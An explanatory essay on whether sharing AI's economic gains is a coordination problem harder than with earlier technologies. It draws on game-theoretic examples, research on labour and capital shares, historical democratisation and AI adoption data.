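# Sharing the benefits of AI broadly: why it is a coordination problem, and whether it is harder than with earlier technologies

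## What sharing AI's benefits means and who would have to cooperate

AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen access to the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence beyond what markets do alone. Interest in it grew because those gains could become very large. AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, is usually called transformative AI.

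Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition in the same essay listed kinds of AI that would probably qualify, including AI able to do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016, at about what it would cost to employ people. A system that lacked many human abilities could still qualify, for instance by speeding up science enough. The part about work resembles the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This part matters most for who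 gains, because most people get their share of economic growth through wages, and if machines do most of the work, income moves towards whoever owns the machines. Economists now study this prospect. The introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume from a September 2025 conference, describes a move from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce.

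OpenAI also made the best-known promise to share. Fortune (2026) found that the company's filings for 2016 and 2017 referred to benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle and adds that the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. In April 2026 the chief executive restated the aims in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which refers to "universal prosperity" and says that governments may need to consider new economic models and that the principles may change. Neither of the later texts includes the word "evenly", and the 2026 text leaves much of the task to governments. None of the three sources specifies how much will be shared, when, or with whom.

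Google DeepMind also describes itself as working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, went further, warning that the gains could go to "a handful of States, companies and individuals" and that governments cannot leave the technology to markets alone. It also found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. But the body could only make recommendations, and its 39 expert members spoke for themselves rather than for their governments.

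### What could be shared, and why anyone would

The promises to share AI's benefits do not define "benefits" precisely. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three things countries could share with each other: the resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and money.

Development resources include compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool compute and grant researchers time on it, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or they could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. But each of these resources is of little use without the others. A country with many chips but no engineers gains little, and engineers tend to leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the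 AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

Sharing access means the recipient doesn't have to pay to build anything. A company can charge less in poorer countries, a government can pay part of the bill, or a developer can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Price and internet access are both barriers. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and Dennis and colleagues estimate that a year's subscription equaled a fifth or more of average annual income per person in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection.

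Money is the most flexible of the three, because recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more. It could reach them through cash transfers, shares in AI companies, foreign aid funded by taxes on AI profits, or a global fund. But sharing money does the least to change who builds AI.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits and wider influence over decisions about it. The first three roughly match the three channels. The four goals can conflict. For example, if the public could decide, it might restrict access to a dangerous model, leaving fewer people able to use it or build on it.

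Which channel looks best depends on the motive for sharing. One motive is economic growth in poorer countries, where most of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty live and where automation could wipe out the advantage of cheap labour. Another is technological self-determination, meaning a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. A third is geopolitical. "Frontier AI states" is Dennis and colleagues' term for the countries, chiefly the United States and China, that host the companies building the most capable general-purpose models. These states may share AI to win allies and markets, to reward countries that accept safety rules, or to give others less reason to race. Both have made gestures towards sharing. China included "shared benefits" among the principles of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and the US pledged $100 million in 2024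 through a partnership to widen access to AI in developing countries.

These motives can conflict. If a country comes to run its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign AI service, that may help its economy grow, but the country loses some self-determination and the supplying state gains leverage over it.

### Who would give up what

AI companies would give up profit, or some of the secrets and exclusive access that produce it. Training methods are often their main asset, so companies would lose more by sharing these methods than by offering a cheap subscription.

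Investors in AI companies would give up returns, and they can influence the decision before any profits exist, because a company that promises away too much may struggle to raise money. OpenAI, for example, once capped shareholders' returns at a high level, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to drop the cap to attract investors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced the completed restructuring, under which the non-profit holds equity then valued at about $130 billion. That is a large sum for a charity, but it now depends on the share price and on what the foundation chooses to do.

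The US and China would give up some of their lead. American export controls on advanced chips exist to keep them from rivals, which is close to the opposite of sharing. In the podcast *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), Manning, one of the researchers behind the three-channel scheme, said that plans to distribute chips or models conflict with many other incentives, above all for states that want to stay ahead. Sharing money is less sensitive, although a state in a close race may feel it has none to spare.

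Other governments would also have to cooperate. A deal might require them to follow safety rules, allow outside monitoring of the chips they receive, or stop trying to build their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). They would also be taking a risk, since a country that plans around promised help and then loses it can end up worse off than if nobody had offered it. Governments that host AI companies, or want to, would have to avoid undercutting each other's taxes.

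Voters in rich countries would give up public money that could have gone to them. Their record on foreign aid is not encouraging, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. If AI is displacing workers at home, voters will presumably want the proceeds spent there first.

### Four problems that go by the name of coordination

In the broad sense, a coordination problem is any situation in which parties could all do better by acting together but may fail to do so. They can fail for four reasons, each with a different remedy: they have not settled on a common standard, each hopes the others will pay, they cannot agree on how to split the gains, or nobody trusts the eventual winner to keep a promise.

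Two states that lead in AI, A and B, are deciding whether to pay into a common fund that brings internet connections, electricity and AI services to poorer countries. A and B would also benefit from new customers, more stable neighbours and fewer governments tempted into risky AI projects of their own. The figures are in billions of dollars a year and exclude the recipients' gains.

States A and B can each pay 10 toward a shared good, and each payment produces benefits worth 7 to A and 7 to B.

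| | B pays | B keeps its money |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A +4, B +4 | A −3, B +7 |
| **A keeps its money** | A +7, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

If both pay, each receives 14 for its 10. But whatever B does, A is better off by 3 if it keeps its money, and the same is true for B, so neither pays and neither gains anything. This is a collective action problem of the kind game theorists call the Prisoners' Dilemma. A penalty of more than 3 for not paying would solve it, if anyone had the power to impose one. Otherwise the states can pay in yearly instalments, each ready to stop for good if the other does. A state that cheats then gains 7 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps paying gains 4 every year. If a state values next year's gain at a fraction *d* of this year's, paying is worth 4/(1 − *d*) in total, which is more than 7 whenever *d* is above three-sevenths. Each state also has to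 monitor the other's payments, because it can't respond to a missed payment it doesn't know about.

**Agreeing on a common standard.** Suppose both states are sure to pay, but the fund could run on either of two incompatible technical systems and neither state minds which. If they choose the same one, each gains 4. If they choose differently, the money goes into two half-useful networks and each loses 3. Once they have agreed, neither has any reason to switch, so all they need is a meeting and a clear announcement. Martin (1992) argued in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* that organisations with many member states suit this sort of problem, but not problems in which members are tempted to cheat. By that reasoning, a UN forum could do well at setting technical standards for AI but badly at getting states to pay.

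**Bargaining over the split.** Suppose the two states care which system the fund buys. If it buys from A's companies, A gains 6 and B gains 2; if it buys from B's, the numbers swap. Both states prefer either deal to no deal, which gives them 0, but they may still spend years without one because each holds out for better terms and hides the least it would accept. The remedy is to change the split. If the fund buys A's system and A pays B 2 in compensation, both gain 4. A concession on another issue would also work.

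In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that almost every international agreement involves first bargaining over terms and then enforcing them, so it is usually a mistake to ask which single game the states are playing. He found that a long future makes the terms easier to enforce, as the instalments showed, but also gives states more reason to hold out for better ones. Suppose the fund will close in twenty years. If A accepts B's system at once, it collects 2 a year, or 40 in all. If A holds out for thirteen years, collecting nothing, and B then gives way, A collects 6 a year for the remaining seven, or 42 in all (a state that discounts the future would give up sooner). If the fund lasted only one year, holding out for that year would forfeit everything.

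A state that promises to share the gains from AI may have no incentive to do so once it has won the race. Suppose states A and B have even odds of winning, and the winner gains 100 while the loser gains nothing. Beforehand, they agree that the winner will put 30 into a fund for the loser, who will by then be so badly off that the money is worth 50 to it. Both want this deal because it raises their expected gain from 50 to 60 (70 if they win, 50 if they lose). But if A wins, it would have 100 if it broke the agreement and only 70 if it kept it. B couldn't retaliate by withholding its own payments, because it has none to make. B can see this in advance, so it won't give up anything in return for A's promise.

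That is a commitment problem, and neither a forum nor a schedule of instalments solves it. The parties have to bind themselves before they know who will win. Each could, for example, give a trustee shares that carry a right to 30% of its AI gains. The windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large, rests on the same reasoning. A company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, but governments usually have no such court above them. The trustee would therefore need to hold the shares before the race is decided, somewhere the winner could not simply take them back.

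## The case that AI is harder to share than earlier technologies

Any valuable technology can run into those four problems. People who expect AI to be harder to share than steam power or electricity also argue that it would remove the conditions that spread the gains from those earlier technologies. Income would go to the owners of machines instead of to workers. The owners, and the governments that tax them, would depend less on everyone else. These changes would happen faster than parliaments can respond. The owners would be a few firms in two countries, with security reasons for restricting access to the technology, and once they had won, they would no longer have an interest in keeping their earlier promises.

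A reader can accept some of these six claims and reject others. They also require different amounts of AI progress. The claims about income and dependence hold in full only under full automation. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use that term for a world where machines are plentiful and can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work in that world, perhaps for high wages, but production wouldn't depend on them.

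| Claim about AI | Earlier technology for comparison | Does it need full automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Income moves from workers to owners | Sewing machines and other factory equipment | Yes, though poor exporting countries could lose sooner |
| People lose the leverage that made elites share | The factories and armies of the industrial age | Mostly |
| Change outruns institutions | Steam power | No |
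| A few firms in two countries lead | Railways | No |
| Wider access spreads dangerous abilities | Electricity | No |
| Promises weaken once the winner is known | North Sea oil | No |

### Income from work and income from machines

A factory that bought more sewing machines had to hire people to run them. As machines became plentiful, workers became the scarce input, so each extra machine earned its owner a little less and wages rose. Economists call everything productive besides labour "capital", and while production required both, their shares of income stayed fairly steady. Capital's share in rich countries has ranged from about 20% to 40%.

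In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI will end this pattern. They started from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which held that inequality tends to grow without limit until a war or some other shock interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital pushed down its returns and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is a poor replacement for labour, at least in the United States. They think Piketty will be right about an automated future, because capital will then be a good replacement for labour.

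The standard production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its capital *K* and labour *L*, makes the difference precise:

*Y* = [*a*Kʳ + (1 − *a*)Lʳ]¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is output, *a* sets the weight of capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift their mix of capital and labour when the relative cost of the two changes by 1%. If competition makes firms pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is *a*/(1 − *a*) × (K/L)ʳ. Extra capital raises capital's share of income when σ is above 1 and lowers it when σ is below 1, which makes *r* negative.

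If capital earns 30% of income and labour 70%, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.43. If capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same, the change in the ratio depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the ratio falls to a tenth of its original value. With an elasticity of 2, *r* is one-half and the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten.

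| After a tenfold rise in capital | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 4% | 58% |
| Total output | +37% | +172% |
| Wages | +88% | +65% |
| Income of capital's owners | −81% | +421% |

A thousandfold rise in capital would take the share in the right-hand column to 93%. But wages rise in both columns, so a falling labour share doesn't by itself make workers poor. That danger comes in the extreme case where a machine can do everything a person can, because no employer will then pay the person more than the machine costs.

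The resulting inequality would depend on who owns the machines. In 2023, the richest 1% of American households held 54% of the publicly traded shares owned by households, and the poorer half held 1%. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), American incomes score 0.42 and American wealth 0.75. If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth earned the same return, income inequality would also reach 0.75, above the highest level recorded in any country (0.63, in South Africa in 2014). Trammell and Patel expect even greater inequality, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, while the firms likely to gain most from AI are private ones that small investors can't buy into. They conclude that little short of a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would stop the gap from growing.

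All of this fails if some important kind of work stays human. Trammell and Patel accept that demand for that work would then soar, and that labour's share might even rise. Economists raised narrower objections, such as Brian Albrecht's that depreciation would keep capital's share from ever reaching 100%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, disputed Trammell and Patel's assumptions that humans will keep owning the machines, that AI systems won't acquire property of their own, and that the law will still protect fortunes of any size. He sees no reason to expect any of this in a world where AI is far better than people at everything. He adds that if governments did stay in charge, output would be so large that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort.

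That is a good reply to the claim that inequality would be ruinous, but sharing would still require a deliberate decision. Mowshowitz argues that however far prices fall, people with no capital and no labour they can sell will starve unless somebody gives them something.

The same mechanism works between countries, where it could cause harm well before full automation. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers but too little equipment, so imported machines and methods raised their output quickly. South Korea, once advised to stick to growing rice, began with cheap manufactured exports and moved on to more complex products. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argued that AI could close this route by making cheap labour less valuable.

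In Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest model, a poor country has workers but no capital, and sells labour-intensive goods such as textiles to pay for imports. An invention then lets producers use more capital and less labour. World output rises, but the poor country's export earnings fall and it ends up worse off in absolute terms, unless capital is already so abundant that the extra output increases demand for workers. Within one country, the government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders, and that governments answer mainly to their own citizens.

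The best objection also comes from their model, in which higher returns encourage people to build more capital, and wages end up higher in the long run if labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of. Wages may not recover if land or minerals are scarce enough to absorb the gains, or if machines replace workers entirely. If machines do replace workers entirely, Trammell and Patel expect each country's relative income to stay roughly at the level set by its initial stock of capital. Few countries could rely on mineral wealth instead, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

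### Why elites shared before

A tax could fix much of this if the people in power wanted to levy one. Nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, knowing that those people would probably vote to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites did this because the alternative was revolution and nobody would have believed a mere promise of money.

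Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority who could carry out a successful revolution only in some years. When the threat is real, the elite can give the poor money or the vote. Giving money costs the elite less, but the poor know the payments will stop as soon as the danger passes. The vote is hard to take back, so it commits the country to redistribution even in years when revolution isn't a threat.

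Suppose a poor household earns 1 a year, or 2 in a year when the state taxes and redistributes as much as it can. A revolution would give it 1.8 every year, after allowing for the damage, and it values next year's income at 90% of this year's. If the threat of revolution arises in one year out of ten, and the elite redistributes only when threatened, its offer is worth the same as a steady 1.19 a year. The household therefore prefers revolution, and only the vote, worth 2 a year, will prevent it. If the threat arises in nine years out of ten, the same policy is worth 1.91 a year, and the elite can prevent revolution without giving up power. Oddly, a well-organised working class, which can threaten revolution often, is therefore more likely to get welfare and less likely to get the vote.

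Britain and Germany fit this pattern. Britain had no strong socialist party, but it widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 amid riots and mass agitation. Its taxes grew from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state first and became a full democracy only in 1919, after military defeat and the threat of revolution. But Acemoglu and Robinson themselves discuss rival explanations based on changing moral values, competition between factions of the elite and pressure from the middle class. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform. The two economists later corrected their proposition about when each outcome occurs, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses, so their general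 logic is more reliable than any exact threshold.

If elites shared because of this kind of leverage, automation threatens sharing. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a fully automated economy to a state that depends on oil revenue. Most governments earn more when their citizens earn more, which gives them a reason to build schools. A government funded by oil, or by taxes on a handful of AI companies, has much less reason to do so. The paper suggests tracking where government revenue comes from. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

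Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument beyond taxes. Even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can stall. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to run everything else. AI could replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials at about the same time, and a government with automated surveillance might stop a protest before it formed. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a coup or a sudden jump in AI's abilities, because countries and firms that kept humans in these roles would fall behind those that didn't. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise treats democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they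 share the assumption that technical progress continues without interruption.

Drago and Laine's own examples weaken the oil comparison. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly above $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. So a ruler who doesn't need the people's taxes may still spend on them. But Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that such rulers spend when they feel threatened, and automated police would make them feel safer.

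Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to preserve large rewards for hard work, and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even when their labour isn't needed. In a reply under their essay, Jan Kulveit argued that engineered diseases would threaten people far more than they would threaten a state run by machines, and that a government facing such threats would see a large free population as a danger to contain. Kulveit's argument is stronger on this point, so the case for optimism depends on democratic institutions already being in place when labour loses its value. Until then, people keep most of their leverage, because a country that has automated half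 its office work still needs millions of taxpayers, voters and soldiers.

### Slow institutions, fast machines

Governments had decades to respond to steam power, and most rich countries did not have labour laws, unions and social safety nets until around the end of the nineteenth century. They may have less time with AI. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

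Programming shows how fast AI is improving. Amodei writes that four years earlier, AI models could hardly write a line of code that made sense, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The forecast rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI's general abilities grow predictably with computing power. Amodei cites over a decade of evidence for them and thinks another year or two of the same would probably be enough to produce the geniuses. That last step is a projection by someone who sells the technology, but the change in programming has already happened.

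But this makes sharing harder only if the economic gains arrive as fast as the abilities do, and slow institutions can delay gains as well as laws. Amodei's example is medicine, where American or European approval of a drug typically takes seven or eight years. If AI designs a hundred new drugs next year, few patients will take them, and few owners will profit, before legislators have had time to think. Amodei also sees a "window of opportunity", since visible risks and public anger have made politicians unusually willing to act. Some delay was also useful, since Amodei thinks detailed safety laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important dangers.

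### Two countries and a handful of firms

A nineteenth-century railway company had to lay new track for every region it served, but an AI company can serve a new country with the model it already has, at little extra cost beyond the computing. Korinek and Stiglitz expect a few "superstar" firms to emerge, partly because of this low cost and partly because of the large fixed cost of building a model and the data that existing users generate. They expect a similar concentration among countries, with the leaders collecting most of the profit. They also think latecomers will find it harder to learn how the technology works, because private companies hold much of the knowledge, whereas governments paid for much of the basic research behind earlier technologies and left it open to all.

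The governments that lead in AI may want to limit who gets it. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment freely within a coalition and deny them to rivals, and he credits American export controls with much of the country's lead over China. Developing countries could benefit by joining the coalition, but they would have to meet its standards first. Sharing would then be a way to compete with rivals, and countries outside the coalition would be left out.

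The claim depends on the leaders keeping both their lead and the profit from it. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded goods that had become cheap to move, and comparatively little went to the railways' owners or engineers. Trammell and Patel, who give this example, think the developers of AI may likewise capture only a small part of its value. Rivals that release open-weight models would also push prices down. Concentration makes an agreement easier to reach, because there are only two governments and a few firms to bring together, but it gives them more reason to leave everyone else out.

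### The danger of wider access

A village that gets electricity can do its neighbours little harm with it, so governments had no security reason to keep electricity scarce. AI is dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find them for someone who wants to shut the hospital down. Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has already shown that leading models pose serious cyber risks, and that biological risks may soon follow. Biological attacks could be worse, because an attacker with an engineered disease has a large advantage over anyone defending against it. Amodei compares today's AI to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them, but he thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear weapons material.

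This argument counts against only one of the three channels of sharing, which is publishing the model. A country can't take back a dangerous model once it has published it, but it can send money abroad or let foreigners use the model through a service that blocks harmful requests. Two of Amodei's proposals, compulsory independent tests and help for allies' cyberdefences, are compatible with wider access. If the useful and harmful abilities really can't be separated, the danger rules out publication, the form of sharing that leaves recipients least dependent on the supplier. They would have to accept either cash or a service that somebody else can switch off.

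### After the race is decided

Timing made a difference in Norway, because its institutions for sharing wealth existed before anyone was rich enough to resist them. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its public oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. According to a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline.

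Companies and governments are promising to share AI's benefits while they race to develop it, and they can revise most of those promises themselves. Drago and Laine give the example of OpenAI's cap on shareholders' returns, which the company dropped long before it had won the race. The commitment problem in the two-state race gets worse as the lead grows, because a winner that no longer needs the loser's chips, customers or goodwill gives up nothing by breaking its promise.

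This reasoning requires a clear winner with a lasting lead, and nobody able to enforce the winner's promise. It doesn't require full automation. One objection follows from Mowshowitz's point about small taxes. A winner with 100 may baulk at handing over 30, but a winner with 10,000 could pay the same 30 with about 0.3 per cent of its gains, and public anger might cost it more than that. Another objection is that commitment problems can be solved. The British elite solved one by giving away power, which it couldn't easily take back, when a promise of money would have failed. Trammell and Patel see some hope that AI itself will help, by monitoring agreements closely and making threats of punishment believable. The race may also never produce a decisive winner, in which case each side would still need the other's cooperation and could keep paying in instalments.

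## The case that markets will spread the gains, and the data on AI use so far

People who trust markets to spread the gains from AI expect several companies to sell similar systems, with none gaining a decisive lead. Competition would then push prices towards the cost of running the systems, and most of the value would go to users. If so, deliberate sharing is largely unnecessary and could do harm by discouraging the investment that makes AI cheap. The gains could reach people through lower prices or higher wages. Both take time, so this view also depends on how fast AI changes the economy.

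### What innovators kept in the past

The best-known figure supporting this case comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators captured 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations, which is the value to society minus the cost of production. The free-market blog Cafe Hayek described this in *What a Bargain!* (2004) as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

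Nobody can observe that surplus directly, so Nordhaus inferred it from productivity and profits. A firm that learns to make a $100 product for $20 less can charge just under $100 and keep the saving until rivals copy the method. If firms usually kept such savings for long, profits would jump whenever productivity grew quickly. Nordhaus looked for that pattern in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001 and found very little of it. By his estimates, innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and that share then shrank by about 20% a year.

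An innovator who at first captures 7% of the yearly gains receives roughly 2% of their present value. If an innovation saves society $1 a year forever, the saving is worth $11.11 today at a discount rate of 9%. The innovator's profits start at 7 cents a year and shrink by 20% annually, so they are worth 24 cents today, or 2.2% of the total.

The estimate covers all productivity growth, including gains from better schooling or management that no innovator could have charged for. It also depends on the normal return on capital it assumes, because only profit above that level counts as a reward for innovation. And it averages across an economy in which rivals copied most innovations fairly soon. An AI company that kept half the gain at first, and whose share shrank by only 5% a year, would end up with 32% of the surplus at the same discount rate.

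Even if the 2.2% figure holds for AI, an industry that added $20 trillion a year to the world's welfare would keep $440 billion of it. Nordhaus's figure doesn't show how the other 97.8% was divided. Lower prices benefit people in proportion to what they buy, so a family that can't get online gains little from cheap AI.

### Competition between AI companies

AI prices have so far fallen, as the market view predicts. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (about 750,000 English words) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. But many buyers move to the newest model, which may write far more text per task, so their bills can rise even as the price of a fixed level of ability falls.

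Open-weight models also push prices down, because any company with enough servers can download one and sell access to it. Competition between these sellers moves the price towards the cost of running the model. The developer of a closed model can then charge a premium only for what the open ones can't yet do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That would be a very short monopoly compared with a patent, which lasts twenty years. This price pressure depends on developers continuing to publish their models, though, and the largest models need expensive hardware that few users in poor countries own.

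Companies also have commercial reasons to give AI away. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a cheaper subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, so the uniform $20 price that Dennis and colleagues criticised soon stopped being the only option. From November, it offered new subscribers a free year, though an introductory offer is easy to withdraw.

### Will wages hold up?

Cheap AI does little for people with no income, so Trammell and Patel's forecast that labour's share of income will vanish is important here. In his January reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that machines will become good replacements for workers and that capital's share of income will rise, but he doubts that it will reach 100%. For that to happen, either people would have to lose their comparative advantage in every task, or capital would have to grow faster than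 the workforce for ever.

Capital stops growing when another machine would earn less than savers require. Albrecht suggests that people want perhaps 3–5% a year for postponing consumption, on top of whatever their machines lose in value. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 2, if capital earns 10% a year at the start, ignoring depreciation, the return falls to 3% + 7%/√*k* once capital has grown to *k* times its original amount. Savers who want 4% stop adding machines when capital reaches 49 times its original amount. Capital's share of income is then 75%, and wages are 2.8 times their original level. Savers who would accept less than 3% never stop, and capital's share approaches 100%.

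Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel skipped the first of these outcomes, in which capital's share of income rises to 50%, 60% or even 70% and then levels off. In that case, labour would still matter and ordinary policies would still work.

He adds that fast progress lowers the ceiling, because an AI chip loses value mainly when a better one comes out. If cutting-edge hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, capital can keep growing without limit only if it earns 33% a year no matter how much of it already exists.

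This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a chip goes out of date when a newer one does the same work for less money, and those savings accumulate. Suppose machines wear out at 5% a year and better models take another 25% a year off their value. The required annual return rises from 8% to 33% of a machine's price. But after five years, a machine that does the original work costs only 24% of the original price, so the required return is slightly less than 8% of the original price. From then on, renting machine work is cheaper than it would have been without progress. Obsolescence may therefore delay the outcome that Trammell and Patel expect without preventing it.

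Albrecht's objection to their remedy, a global tax on capital, is stronger. With a 50% tax, savers who insist on a 4% return after tax need 8% before tax. In the example, capital then stops growing at about twice its original amount, and wages rise by 12% instead of 180%. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, their income would rise by only 46%. An agreement between all countries would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it couldn't stop them from spending their money instead of investing it. The objection depends on savers being this unwilling to accept a lower return, and it isn't persuasive under full automation, when there are no wages left to protect. Albrecht also relays the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

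Albrecht's supply-and-demand model has one kind of worker and one economy, so it can show that average wages rise but not how the gains are distributed. A call-centre worker in Manila and a nurse in Boston could fare very differently. Albrecht says he has no idea what happens to inequality if AI can do everything people can.

### How much time there is

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as organisations can change. Factories took around forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and workflows. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative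 AI by August 2024, but the time they spent using it made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, wages, schools and tax systems have decades to adjust, and the warning about slow parliaments is much weaker. Their argument is compatible with powerful AI, so impressive new models wouldn't be enough to refute it. They still want governments to strengthen safety nets and redistribute some of the gains.

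The number of people who have tried AI grew much faster than the comparison with electric motors would suggest. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools within three years, a faster start than the internet or the smartphone. But reorganising a hospital around a chatbot takes years, far longer than the minute it takes to try one. The two views therefore lead to different predictions about how much people use AI, and for what.

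### Who uses AI

Microsoft produces the broadest regular estimate of AI use, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the reporting period. It starts with anonymised data that devices send back to it, then adjusts for each country's operating systems, devices, internet access and population. Someone who used AI once counts the same as someone who uses it daily. The figures presumably depend more on the adjustments where most people go online by phone. Microsoft sells AI services, so it has an interest in showing that adoption is growing.

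The figures up to March come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the second-quarter edition covered 147 economies. The headline numbers from that edition come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Global North broadly means the rich countries.

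| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North as a multiple of South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

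AI use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period. Measured in percentage points, adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, as Microsoft warned in May. But most technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. If rich countries start earlier, the gap in percentage points widens for years even when poor countries eventually catch up. The ratio of use in the North to use in the South is a better guide, and it has hardly changed. So the South isn't clearly falling further behind, but markets haven't begun to close the gap either.

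A country can use AI widely without building it. IT之家 reported that AI use reached 64.3% in Singapore in the second quarter, while the United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st with 33.0%. Use is also growing quickly in some poorer countries. Twelve of the fifteen economies where it grew fastest between mid-2025 and March 2026 were in Asia, including Laos, Mongolia, Vietnam and Cambodia.

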